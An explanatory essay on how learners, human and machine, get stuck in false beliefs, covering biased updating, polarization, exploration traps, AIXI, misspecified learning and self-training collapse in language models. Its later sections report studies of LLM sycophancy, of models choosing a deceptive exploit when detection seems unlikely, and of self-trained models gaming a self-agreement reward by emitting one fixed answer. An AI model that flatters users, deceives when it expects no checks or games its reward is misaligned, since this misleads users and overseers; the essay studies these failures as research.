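Suppose a woman has met ten dogs and remembers nine of them as dangerous. The next dog she meets wags its tail, which she thinks a friendly dog is three times as likely to do as a dangerous one. Her odds that this dog is dangerous should fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. Because that is below her starting estimate that 90 per cent of dogs are dangerous, that estimate should also fall, to 89 per cent. But she still thinks this dog is probably dangerous, so she panics and remembers it as dangerous. She now remembers ten dangerous dogs out of eleven, which raises her estimate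 to 91 per cent. After 90 dogs that all wag their tails, she remembers 99 dangerous dogs out of 100, whereas exact updating would have convinced her that most dogs are friendly. In a severe phobia, fear may also make her see a playful jump as a lunge.

The main objection is that this cannot happen to an exact Bayesian. If a learner knows how likely friendly and dangerous dogs are to wag their tails, a strong prior makes it slower to change its mind but does not reverse the direction of the evidence. So the learner must be departing from Bayes' rule, for example by rounding 75 per cent up to certainty. The model in the second case above also grew more confident of a falsehood, but it did so because an auxiliary assumption changed what the evidence meant.

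In an online discussion of trapped priors, the commenter zhukeepa accepted the objection and attributed the trap to limited computing power. On this account, a real mind can consider only a few hypotheses at once, and looks for others only when those explain the evidence poorly. Someone might believe that there are no polar bears nearby, but that there is plenty of unreliable evidence for them. That belief explains each reported sighting tolerably well, so the person never considers that the bears might be real, and that hypothesis never gains support. Such a person is a misspecified learner who never adds hypotheses because the existing ones explain the evidence well enough. Another commenter doubted that this was the whole explanation, because people sometimes find a possibility too frightening to consider. Both commenters argued mostly from introspection.

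### When a learner stores its reading and forgets the evidence

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, prove that a related habit can make a learner permanently wrong. In their model, the truth is either A or B, and signals arrive one at a time. Some signals clearly favour A or B. Others are ambiguous and occur equally often whether A or B is true, so an exact learner would ignore them. The learner in the model instead interprets each ambiguous signal as support for whichever answer it currently thinks is more likely, then stores that interpretation and forgets that the signal was ambiguous.

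Suppose 60 per cent of signals are ambiguous, and two thirds of the clear ones point to the truth. A learner that leans the wrong way puts these on the wrong side:

- all of the ambiguous signals, which are 60 per cent of the total
- the misleading third of the clear signals, which is another 13 per cent

The learner therefore records 73 per cent of signals as evidence for the falsehood and 27 per cent as evidence for the truth. Each recorded signal doubles or halves its odds on the falsehood. If it keeps favouring the falsehood for 100 signals, they typically multiply those odds by about 10¹⁴. An exact learner would count only the 40 clear signals, which typically multiply the odds on the truth by about 10,000.

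A lucky run of clear signals early on can still lead the learner to the right answer. If it starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, it has roughly a 12 per cent chance of ending up with the right one. In the other 88 per cent of cases, it becomes ever more certain of the wrong answer.

Whether a learner can keep a false belief indefinitely depends on how much of the evidence is ambiguous. If two thirds of clear signals are right, the learner always reaches the truth when fewer than a quarter of all signals are ambiguous, because the clear signals then outweigh the ones it misreads. When more than a quarter are ambiguous, the false belief can persist.

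Fryer and colleagues also follow two learners who see the same signals, one starting at 75 per cent for A and the other at 25 per cent. Early in the sequence, after three clear signals for A, one for B and three ambiguous ones, the first learner is at 99 per cent for A and the second at 14 per cent. If they had ignored the ambiguous signals, both would favour A, at 92 and 57 per cent.

A learner that must act at once can sensibly interpret an ambiguous signal according to its current view, just as a doctor who must treat a patient today should go with the likelier diagnosis. The mistake is to record the guess as a finding, as an AI Village agent does when it keeps a conclusion in its notes without the doubts behind it. Keeping the original evidence would prevent the error, and so would guessing more randomly. With the numbers above, a learner will reach the truth if it follows its current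 view on fewer than 61 per cent of ambiguous signals and goes against it on the rest. A patient learner can do even better by interpreting ambiguous signals at random for a long time, then trusting its view.

Their second model concerns a quantity instead of a yes-or-no question, and comes closer to a trapped prior. The learner adjusts each measurement towards its current estimate, then updates on the adjusted value as if it were the raw one, so its current estimate counts twice. If the learner starts out as unsure of the quantity as a single measurement would leave it, its original estimate keeps half of the total weight forever. In that case, a learner that starts with an estimate of 10 degrees for a room at 20 ends up at 15 on average, however many readings it takes. Each reading moves the estimate in the right direction, but by less than the one before.

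To test whether people behave like this, Fryer and colleagues had 608 people read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants rated which way each summary pointed, and gave their own views before and after. Their initial views influenced their ratings, which differed by about 0.8 standard deviations between the two extremes of opinion. On each topic, about a third of participants ended up further from the average view than they started, and 55 per cent did so on at least one topic. Some of that could be noise, since people rarely give the same rating twice. Views spread out significantly on climate change but not on the death penalty. The experiment therefore supports the first step of the model, biased reading, better than the second. The researchers also concede that no experiment of this kind can rule out Bayesian updating, because participants may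 have had background beliefs that the experiment didn't measure.

### When two exact learners should move apart

If those background beliefs differ, two people who both follow Bayes' rule can see the same evidence and shift their beliefs in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that White is winning. One thinks Smith is White and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is Black and concludes that Jones is.

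The same idea has been applied to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. Both groups became more convinced of their original view, which many psychologists took as clear proof of irrationality.

Suppose Alice is 80 per cent confident that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80 per cent confident that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that if the experts are right, 90 per cent of studies reach the correct answer, but if they are wrong, their bias makes studies no better than coin flips. She then reads two studies that reach opposite conclusions. The probability of those results, in that order, is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. The conflict is therefore evidence that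 the experts are wrong, and because Alice thinks they probably disagree with her, her confidence rises to 88 per cent. Bob, whose views are the reverse of hers, reads the same studies, and his confidence that the death penalty deters murder falls from 20 to 12 per cent.

One of them is mistaken and has become more confident by reasoning correctly. More studies may not fix this. If the studies keep splitting evenly, Alice approaches 94 per cent and Bob 6 per cent, and they stay there. Both end up sure that the experts are wrong, but the studies can't settle their disagreement, because "it deters and the experts deny it" and "it does not deter and the experts say it does" predict exactly the same studies.

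Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, points out that, by Doob's theorem, such a split can last only when a false hypothesis predicts the same evidence as the true one. The paper also shows that people's beliefs can diverge on several issues at once. In its example, one person thinks the liberal answer is 62.5 per cent likely to be right on the economy and also on immigration, and another thinks the same of the conservative answers. After learning only that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, each becomes 75 per cent confident of their own side on both issues.

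This does not prove that the participants in 1979 reasoned like Alice, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that they did. In their own experiment, 417 people saw how common four diseases were and then received two conflicting test results. When Bayes' rule recommended more confidence in the initial diagnosis, 43 per cent of those asked to pick the more believable test became more confident, compared with 22 per cent when the results should have cancelled out. But among people who did not have to pick a test, the most common response was to become less confident, even when Bayes' rule recommended the opposite. On average, people's confidence shifted in the right direction, but many individuals still got it wrong.

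### Do people protect beliefs that matter to them?

In *Troubles with Bayesianism*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2018) argues that Bayesian explanations of this kind miss the main cause. In his view, people have a "psychological immune system" that protects their sense of themselves as good, smart and competent. Contrary evidence causes discomfort, and people change their beliefs in whatever way relieves it. If a belief matters little to them, they keep it because that is easier than changing it. In one set of studies, people who had merely thought up a link between being a good firefighter and taking risks held on to it despite extensive data to the contrary. People defend beliefs that are central to who they are by believing them more strongly.

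The dispute centers on a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, in which participants read an invented article reporting proof that the New Testament was a fraud. Christians who accepted the article as true became more confident that Jesus was the son of God, while those who rejected it did not change their views. Jern and colleagues had suggested that believers expect challenges to their faith, so one more challenge fits what they believe. Mandelbaum replies that this can't explain the people who accepted the article, because no Bayesian can accept evidence against a claim and then believe the claim more. Mandelbaum also doubts that people have the priors that Alice and Bob need, since people usually overestimate how many others agree with them.

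Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, disputes both the evidence and the conclusion. Only twelve Christians in Batson's study accepted the article, all from one youth programme for high school girls, and nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. A later series of experiments looked for the same effect on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and never found it. The death penalty result reappears when people describe afterwards how their views changed, but not when researchers measure those views before and after. If people strengthened their cherished beliefs whenever someone refuted them, the effect should be easy to find. These failures are a serious problem for Mandelbaum's strongest argument, although people may still stubbornly keep their beliefs without strengthening them.

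Haydar also replies that nobody could follow Bayes' rule literally, because the calculations would be far too large. A mind with limited resources has to work from a sample of what it knows, and Haydar assumes that the sample favors evidence that was useful before. The evidence that first produced a belief would then be overrepresented whenever the person reconsiders it, and a person could sincerely accept a new article and still leave it out of the sample. This account doesn't assume that the evidence threatens anyone's self-image. But Haydar admits that scientists don't understand well how the mind chooses its samples, and without a theory of that choice, the account could fit almost any result. If the account is right, someone can update correctly on every piece of evidence they consider and still keep a false belief, because the evidence against it rarely comes to mind.

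## How can a learner's own choices hide the evidence that would correct it?

A software agent that believes a button is broken, and so never clicks it, will not find out that the button works. It can keep this false belief without misreading or explaining away any evidence, because the belief stops it from producing the evidence that would correct it. Any learner that chooses what to try, and sees results only for what it tries, can get stuck this way.

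### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. It knows that the safe option pays off half the time. The risky option pays off 70 per cent of the time, but the learner starts by considering every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. It always picks the option that looks better, and tries the risky one when they are tied.

After *s* successes and *f* failures with the risky option, the learner's estimate of its payoff rate is, by Bayes' rule, (*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2). Once failures outnumber successes, this estimate falls below one half and the learner switches to the safe option. It never switches back, because choosing the safe option gives it no new evidence about the risky one.

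Let *q* be the probability that failures ever get ahead. The first try fails with probability 0.3, and the learner gives up at once. Otherwise successes lead by one, and failures must first draw level and then take the lead. Each of those steps has probability *q*, so

*q* = 0.3 + 0.7*q*²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. Successes tend to pull further ahead over time, so failures are not certain to overtake them, which rules out 1. The probability that they ever do is therefore 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Of the learners that give up, 70 per cent do so after a single failure.

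A learner that gives up on the risky option after one failure believes only weakly that the option is worse than the safe one. It estimates the risky option's payoff rate at 33 per cent and still sees a 25 per cent chance that this option is better. Its confidence fits the results it has seen, so it hasn't broken Bayes' rule. But the belief lasts forever because the learner never tries the option again, and it misses about 200 payoffs in every 1,000 choices as a result.

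The opposite mistake, overrating the risky option, corrects itself because the learner keeps choosing that option. If it paid off only 30 per cent of the time, a learner might have a lucky start, but failures would be certain to outnumber successes eventually, after 2.5 tries on average. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They show that it biases learners against risky options, and also against new ones, which may look worse at first than they really are. A learner can therefore appear to dislike risk or change when it doesn't.

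### What exploration costs

Occasional exploration removes the trap. Suppose a learner has given up on the risky option but still tries it once in every 20 choices. If it has seen one more failure than success, it needs 2.5 more tries on average for the two to be equal, so it returns to the risky option after about 50 choices. Another run of failures may drive it away again, but successes eventually outnumber failures by so much that it stays.

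Continuing to explore loses rewards when the learner was right to give up on the risky option. If that option gives a reward only 30 per cent of the time, trying it once in every 20 choices loses about 10 rewards per 1,000 choices. The learner can reduce this loss by exploring less and less often without ever stopping. For example, if it tries the risky option with probability 1/*n* on its *n*th choice, it makes about 7 tries in the first 1,000 choices and about 14 in the first million. The average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, but the learner also corrects mistakes more and more slowly.

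A learner that plans ahead would explore more than one that cares only about the next reward, since it can keep using any better option it finds. But if it values later rewards less than earlier ones, enough early failures will still make it abandon an option for good.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that trying an option less often can bias beliefs about it, even if learners never abandon it. Suppose many learners each try an option that pays off 70 per cent of the time. Those that succeed try it nine more times, and those that fail try it only once more. On average, the first group will see it pay off 73 per cent of the time and the second only 35 per cent. The average across all learners is 62 per cent, because those that succeed at first collect more data to correct their first impression than those that fail.

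Denrell and March find that learners choose risky and new activities more often if they adapt slowly, imprecisely or with an unreliable memory, because a bad first result then influences them less. But these learners are also more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

### Learning traps in people

Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. They studied a trap that arises from a tendency to pay attention to too few features, even without bad luck.

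*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that shows how this happens. In it, 101 people played beekeepers, with 16 kinds of cartoon bee that differed in their legs, wings, antennae and body pattern. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and a spotted body. Harvesting honey earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost 10 cents if they were dangerous. In half of the conditions, players got feedback on every hive. In the other half, they got feedback only on hives they chose to harvest.

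Suppose a two-legged, spotted bee stings a player, who concludes that all two-legged bees are dangerous. If she then avoids every two-legged bee, she never discovers that the striped ones are harmless. In a final test, players who had received feedback only on hives they harvested chose correctly 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.5 per cent for players who also received feedback on hives they avoided. The first group's choices also fitted a rule based on a single feature, such as the number of legs, more closely, so they were not simply guessing more.

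Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task to test whether the trap came from too little feedback or from the learner's control over it. A simulated learner that saw results only for the bees it approached fell into the trap. Another that received the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen bees, avoided it. In the simulation, then, the trap came from the learner's choice of what to observe.

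Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, ran a similar task with about 75 people in each of six groups. By the final test, 5.3 per cent of people with full feedback were using a one-feature rule, compared with 21.3 per cent of those who saw only the results of approaching a bee. The figure rose to 42.7 per cent when the researchers arranged the early bees so that a single feature seemed to explain the losses. They also tried to prevent the trap by showing every kind of safe bee before the first dangerous one, but 28.9 per cent still fell into it. With groups this small, the difference between that and 21.3 per cent could be chance, but it is not an improvement.

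In the 2018 experiments, people also fell into the trap despite several measures expected to help. Children may be less vulnerable. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its true structure better, although exploring could lead to greater losses.

But people are less easily trapped than the learner with two options. In the 2015 experiment, players who got feedback only by harvesting initially harvested more than the others, which suggests they valued the information. In Liu and colleagues' version, 48 per cent of people with limited feedback and randomly ordered bees learned the correct rule. Rich and Gureckis also note that researchers have found the original hot stove effect, with a single unpredictable option, surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

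### Beliefs that are wrong only about untried actions

In 1993 the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does what seems best given its beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens as a result, but they may be wrong about what would happen if the player acted differently. The learner that has given up on the risky option is in this position, because it correctly expects the safe option to pay off half the time and observes only the safe option's results.

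A learner's choices can hide corrective evidence even when its prior gives every possibility some weight. The most extreme example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions that maximise its expected future reward. No real machine could run it, but theorists have used it as an ideal of intelligent behaviour.

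Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad choice of prior can make AIXI follow almost any fixed set of instructions. Suppose, for example, that the instruction is "always choose the safe option". Their "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys, but gives it zero reward forever after a single disobedient act, an outcome they call hell.

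Suppose the agent starts out 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell, and rewards range from 0 to 1. The agent values disobeying at 0.01 at most, or thereabouts, since it sees only a 1 per cent chance of any reward. Obeying is worth 0.5, so the agent obeys. Everything it observes is equally likely whether or not hell exists, so its belief in hell stays at exactly 99 per cent, however long it lives. It would disobey only if it expected obedience to bring almost no reward.

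This result shows that a learner can fail to explore even when it considers every computable possibility with unlimited computing power. It does not show that a sensible prior would have the same effect, because Leike and Hutter chose the prior to produce it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck on any option in a choice like the two-option example if that option's expected reward is above zero.

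Adding exploration helps AIXI too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. An agent that is 99 per cent sure of hell would then occasionally act as if there were none. It would soon find out if it was wrong, but it would lose everything if it was right, so exploration is safe only where the learner can recover from its mistakes.

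### Beliefs that are wrong about everything

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016 to cover misspecified learners whose actions affect the data they see. As in Berk's theorem, such a learner settles on the closest available hypothesis. In equilibrium, its actions are best given its belief, and its belief is the available hypothesis that best fits the data those actions produce.

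In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a learner can be wrong even about the results of its own actions. Suppose a risky option succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 50 per cent, but the learner considers only rates of 60 per cent or more for the risky option. Its estimate settles at 60 per cent, the closest rate it considers. It therefore chooses the risky option forever, even though it sees that option fail most of the time. Exploration would not help, because the learner already has the evidence it needs but cannot draw the right conclusion from it.

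Competition may not eliminate such learners either. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) considers populations in which views of the world spread if the people who hold them earn more. Under some conditions, a mistaken view can invade a population of people with a correct one. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that results depend only on their own choices may act as if they had committed to a strategy in advance, and their opponents may then give way. The result applies only where learners affect each other's behaviour.

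Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, ask what happens when a misspecified learner explores by posterior sampling. They give a complete answer for two actions and two hypotheses that recommend different actions. They illustrate this with a firm choosing between a high and a low price. Suppose weekly revenue really averages £5,000 at the high price and £6,000 at the low one. The firm considers only two forecasts, one that recommends the high price and one that recommends the low price. The invented numbers below, in thousands of pounds, produce each possible outcome.

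| Forecast that recommends the high price | Forecast that recommends the low price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High price 7, low price 4 | High price 4, low price 7 | The firm settles on the low price |
| High price 5, low price 4 | High price 3, low price 6 | The firm settles on either price, depending on luck |
| High price 7, low price 6 | High price 5, low price 8 | The firm never settles |

In the first row, the low-price forecast is closer to the truth at both prices, so all the evidence favours it. The firm would also settle on a forecast that was exactly right at both prices if the other was wrong at both. But a forecast that is closer at both prices can still lead the firm to charge the wrong price. For example, if one forecast were 6 and 5.5 and the other were 2 and 9, the firm would settle on the first and charge the high price.

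In the second row, each forecast is exactly right about the price it recommends. The longer the firm charges the high price, the surer it becomes of the high-price forecast, and the less it experiments. If it settles on the high price, it loses £1,000 a week forever. Forcing it to charge the low price one week in 20 would not change its mind. The low-price week counts against the high-price forecast, but each of the other 19 weeks counts just as strongly in its favour. The firm cannot combine the correct half of each forecast, so it needs a third forecast more than extra data.

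In the third row, each forecast is too optimistic about the price it recommends and exactly right about the other price. Charging either price therefore makes the firm favour the forecast that recommends the other one. The firm keeps switching between them and charges each price about half the time. It never settles on either forecast, but its losses continue. Dai and colleagues expect that a learner with more hypotheses will less often keep switching among all of them forever, because it will usually narrow them down to one or a few.

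### "Epistemic Traps" and the case of sycophancy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It argues that sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), hallucination and deception persist because models learn with the wrong set of hypotheses.

Xu and colleagues describe a loop. A model's behaviour determines the feedback it receives, the feedback determines which of its available hypotheses fits best, and that hypothesis determines which behaviour seems best, which starts the loop again. A behaviour that leads back to itself is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Xu and colleagues also cover learners that never settle, using Esponda and Pouzo's broader concept of Berk-Nash rationalizability. They start with every possible action and repeatedly remove any that no belief could justify, counting only beliefs the learner could form from the remaining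 actions. A learner that follows the loop can persist only in actions that survive this process.

In their example of sycophancy, a user says something false, and the model either agrees or corrects the user. Each answer has some chance of earning a reward. Xu and colleagues assume that the model cannot estimate the two chances separately. It has a single number, θ, for how much users value agreement. It expects a reward with probability θ if it agrees and 1 − θ if it corrects the user, so it agrees whenever θ is above one half. The best-fitting value is

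θ = (share of answers that agree × reward rate for agreeing) + (share that correct × (1 − reward rate for correcting))

Suppose agreeing earns a reward 60 per cent of the time and correcting 80 per cent. The model estimates the chance of a reward as θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. If it always agrees, it arrives at θ = 0.6, which puts the chance for correcting at only 0.4, so it keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, it arrives at θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting. θ ends up above 0.5 whenever the model agrees more than 75 per cent of the time. A model that agrees 80 per cent of the time arrives at θ = 0.52, so it still favours agreeing even though most of its corrections earn a reward.

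The outcome depends on which rewards are above one half:

- If only corrections earn a reward more than half the time, the model always ends up honest.
- If only agreement does, it always ends up sycophantic.
- If both do, either habit can sustain itself.
- If neither does, the model switches back and forth, because each failure makes the other answer look better.

A learner that tried both honest and sycophantic answers and estimated their rewards separately would become honest whenever honesty was rewarded more. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than sycophancy is not enough, and that training must also reward sycophancy less than half the time. They apply the same equations to hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with a plainer truth.

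Their account of deception instead limits how risky the model can believe deception to be. Honesty earns 10 points, and a deceptive exploit earns 100 if it succeeds or loses 100 if someone detects it, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 45 per cent. If the model's beliefs rule out any chance above 10 per cent, it will keep deceiving however often it fails, like the learner whose beliefs ruled out a payoff rate below 60 per cent. A model that always puts the chance at 90 per cent or more will always be honest, even if nobody is checking. Xu and colleagues recommend building models with this kind of pessimism, though in a world without checks such a model would be safe because of a persistent false belief.

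### What the experiments show about training

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models from four developers: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy experiment, a user made false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user, receiving a score of 0 or 1 after each choice. Its prompt included an instruction to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and the results of its last ten choices. The researchers tried 100 combinations of reward rates, with ten runs of 50 choices for each.

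The models behaved much as the theory predicts. They almost always corrected the user when only corrections usually earned a reward, and mostly agreed when only agreement usually did. When both usually earned a reward, the results varied widely between runs. When neither usually did, the models switched most often between correcting and agreeing.

But this pattern does not show that the models confuse honesty with agreement. A learner that estimates each reward separately, explores too little and remembers only ten choices would behave in much the same way. It has no reason to try the other answer if its first one usually earns a reward. If neither usually does, the answer it has been giving soon looks worse than the one it has not tried lately, so it switches. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models do not know the true rewards, but it does not show whether they are misspecified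 or are ordinary learners in a learning trap.

A better test would show the model a history for which the two explanations predict different choices. For example, if 10 of 16 agreements and 3 of 4 corrections had earned a reward, a learner with separate estimates would see success rates of 63 and 75 per cent and correct the user. A learner with a single θ would estimate it at 11/20, or 0.55, and agree. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison.

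The deception experiment gives even weaker support, because the prompts supplied the beliefs. The prompt for the "overconfident" model put the risk of detection below 10 per cent and included the words "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models chose the exploit nearly every time, even when it always failed. The "pessimistic" models, which were told to assume a risk above 90 per cent, almost never chose it. This shows that an instruction can outweigh a visible record of failure, but not that the models were unable to represent a different risk, since the same models behaved differently with a different prompt.

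Neither experiment changed any weights, so neither directly tests the claim that training produces these traps. Xu and colleagues reply that learning from a prompt resembles Bayesian updating, but training changes the weights by a different process. The simplest form of reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to the reward it receives. With two possible answers, this method tends to shift probability towards the one with the higher average reward, although slowly if the model rarely gives that answer. The method doesn't require θ and has no dividing line at 75 per cent agreement.

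Sycophancy may also have a simpler cause. As Xu and colleagues point out, the human ratings used in training often favour agreement over accuracy. If agreeing earns more reward, a learner with correct beliefs about its rewards will also become sycophantic. Their theory differs from this explanation only in predicting that a model will stay sycophantic even when honesty earns more. Researchers could test this by taking a model that agrees with 90 per cent of false claims and training it with rewards of 60 per cent for agreeing and 80 per cent for correcting. If Xu and colleagues are right, the model should keep agreeing, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning should gradually make it honest.

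## What happens when a system learns from its own outputs?

A system that counts its own outputs as new evidence can become more confident in a false belief without learning anything about the world. This can happen when a model trains on its own answers, when an agent rereads its notes, when agents read each other's posts, and when a person and a chatbot keep agreeing.

Suppose an agent thinks its disk is as likely to be faulty as fine. It runs a test whose result is three times as likely if the disk is faulty, which brings the odds of a fault to 3 to 1. It then writes "disk probably faulty" in its notes. If it triples the odds again each time it reads the note, they will reach 729 to 1 after five readings, although the agent has run only one test.

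Outside evidence may not correct the false belief. Suppose the disk is fine, and before each later reading the agent runs another test, which favours a working disk by 3 to 1. Each test divides the odds that the disk is failing by three, and the next reading multiplies them by three, so they return to 729 to 1 however many tests the agent runs. If it had counted the first test only once, five new tests would have left the odds at 81 to 1 in favour of a working disk.

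### Training on majority votes

Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually needs correct answers to check the model against. In 2025, several research groups replaced these with a vote among the model's own answers. The model attempts each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every attempt that gave that answer.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a single question. If *p* is the share of attempts that give the majority answer, then training that fully exploited one vote would change it to

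new share = *p* × e^(1/β) ÷ (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Here β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. When β is 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60 per cent. The wrong answer wins the vote, so the correct share falls to 20 per cent, then 8, then 3. A model that starts at 60 per cent correct improves to 80 per cent, then 92, then 97. Each step of real training changes the share by less than this, but usually in the same direction.

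Training updates the model as if each vote were an observation 2.7 times as likely when the majority answer is right as when it is wrong. The first vote may well carry some information, because a model's answers are often correct. But later votes mostly repeat the first, and training rewards the answer again each time.

Correct labels may also come too late. After ten rounds, the model in the example gives the right answer about once in 33,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning can reward the right answer only if the model produces it, which would take about 2,000 rounds on average at 16 attempts per round. The model has in effect stopped trying the right answer, like the learner that stopped choosing the risky option.

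Researchers knew about this problem before language models became widespread. Image classifiers often learned from pseudo-labels, their own guesses about unlabelled pictures. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues called the tendency of these classifiers to overfit to their own wrong guesses "confirmation bias". One of their remedies was to include a minimum number of human-labelled pictures in every batch, so that the classifier received outside evidence throughout training.

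### What happened in the experiments

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tried majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. They trained it on three sets of problems, with 32 attempts at each problem, and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its best, the model scored about twice as high as before training. With two of the training sets, it roughly matched a model trained with the correct answers.

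On the third set, of about 17,000 harder problems, the score peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed as the model's agreement with itself rose sharply. When the researchers read its outputs, they found near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

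Later experiments found similar collapses. He et al. adjusted the settings for five methods that reward a model for agreement or confidence, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of several models stayed stable during prolonged majority-vote training, a maths model training on maths problems.

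But a collapsed model may not believe its answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer, which matched its other attempts. Under the working definition in the first section, a claim counts as a belief only if it predicts how the model reasons as well as what it asserts. The "0" did not predict the model's reasoning, so it is better described as a habit that training rewarded.

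When a model gradually strengthens one plausible wrong answer, the result looks more like a false belief. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, using three small models and multiple-choice questions with ten options. In most runs, they trained a model on a single question until it gave one option a probability of 95 per cent. On hard questions, that option was often wrong.

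Luck matters early on. In the 40 and 60 per cent example, if each vote counts eight attempts, the correct answer would win about 29 per cent of votes, and a few such wins could put it in the lead. Once one answer is clearly ahead, each vote tends to widen the gap. Before training, Hwang and colleagues used measurements of each model to simulate this process. Their simulations predicted the winning options more accurately than a statistical model that they fitted to the results afterwards.

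Training also continued for 300 steps on some groups of questions. The answer never changed on any of the 1,792 questions where it had settled. This is strong evidence that voting does not correct its own mistakes, but every reward came from the models' own votes, so the experiment does not show whether outside evidence would have corrected the wrong answers.

Shafayat and colleagues used some outside evidence to prevent the collapse rather than to reverse it. They set aside 1 per cent of the problems, along with their correct answers, and stopped training when the model's score on them peaked. This kept most of the improvement. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse for as long as they continued the training.

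Another remedy was to take the labels from the original model, before this training, and keep them fixed. Those labels can still be wrong, but the model can't make them worse by becoming more confident. Training was more stable, and the final scores were comparable.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a safeguard that steps in when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. According to the survey, the reward still depends on the model's own answers even then. It describes rewards from outside the model as more promising, such as those based on running a program's tests, which a wrong program fails however confident the model is.

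### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The calculation for a single question leaves out the other questions in the batch. A model normally trains on hundreds at once, and they all change the same weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that in the models they measured, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

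The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. If a model makes a different mistake on each question, the pushes from those mistakes largely cancel out, while the pushes from correct labels share a direction and add up. In a batch of *n* questions, the combined push from unrelated errors grows roughly in proportion to the square root of *n*, while a shared signal grows in proportion to *n*. Quadrupling the batch size therefore quadruples the signal but only doubles the push from errors.

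Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. When they flipped 30 per cent of them at random, the weights still moved in the right direction on average. They then flipped about the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. This time the weights moved slightly away from the right direction, because the false labels favoured shorter answers on every question.

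With ordinary majority votes, the errors behaved like the random ones. Before training, the majority of the model's answers were wrong on 66 of the hardest problems in a standard maths test. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would explain. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when He and colleagues trained a model on single problems that it mostly got wrong, using confidence as the reward. The model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

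Training on majority votes can therefore correct some false answers, with help from questions that the model gets right. But 53 of the 66 wrong majorities remained. On the full test, training on votes raised the share of problems with a correct majority from 75 to 77 per cent, while training with correct answers raised it to 85 per cent.

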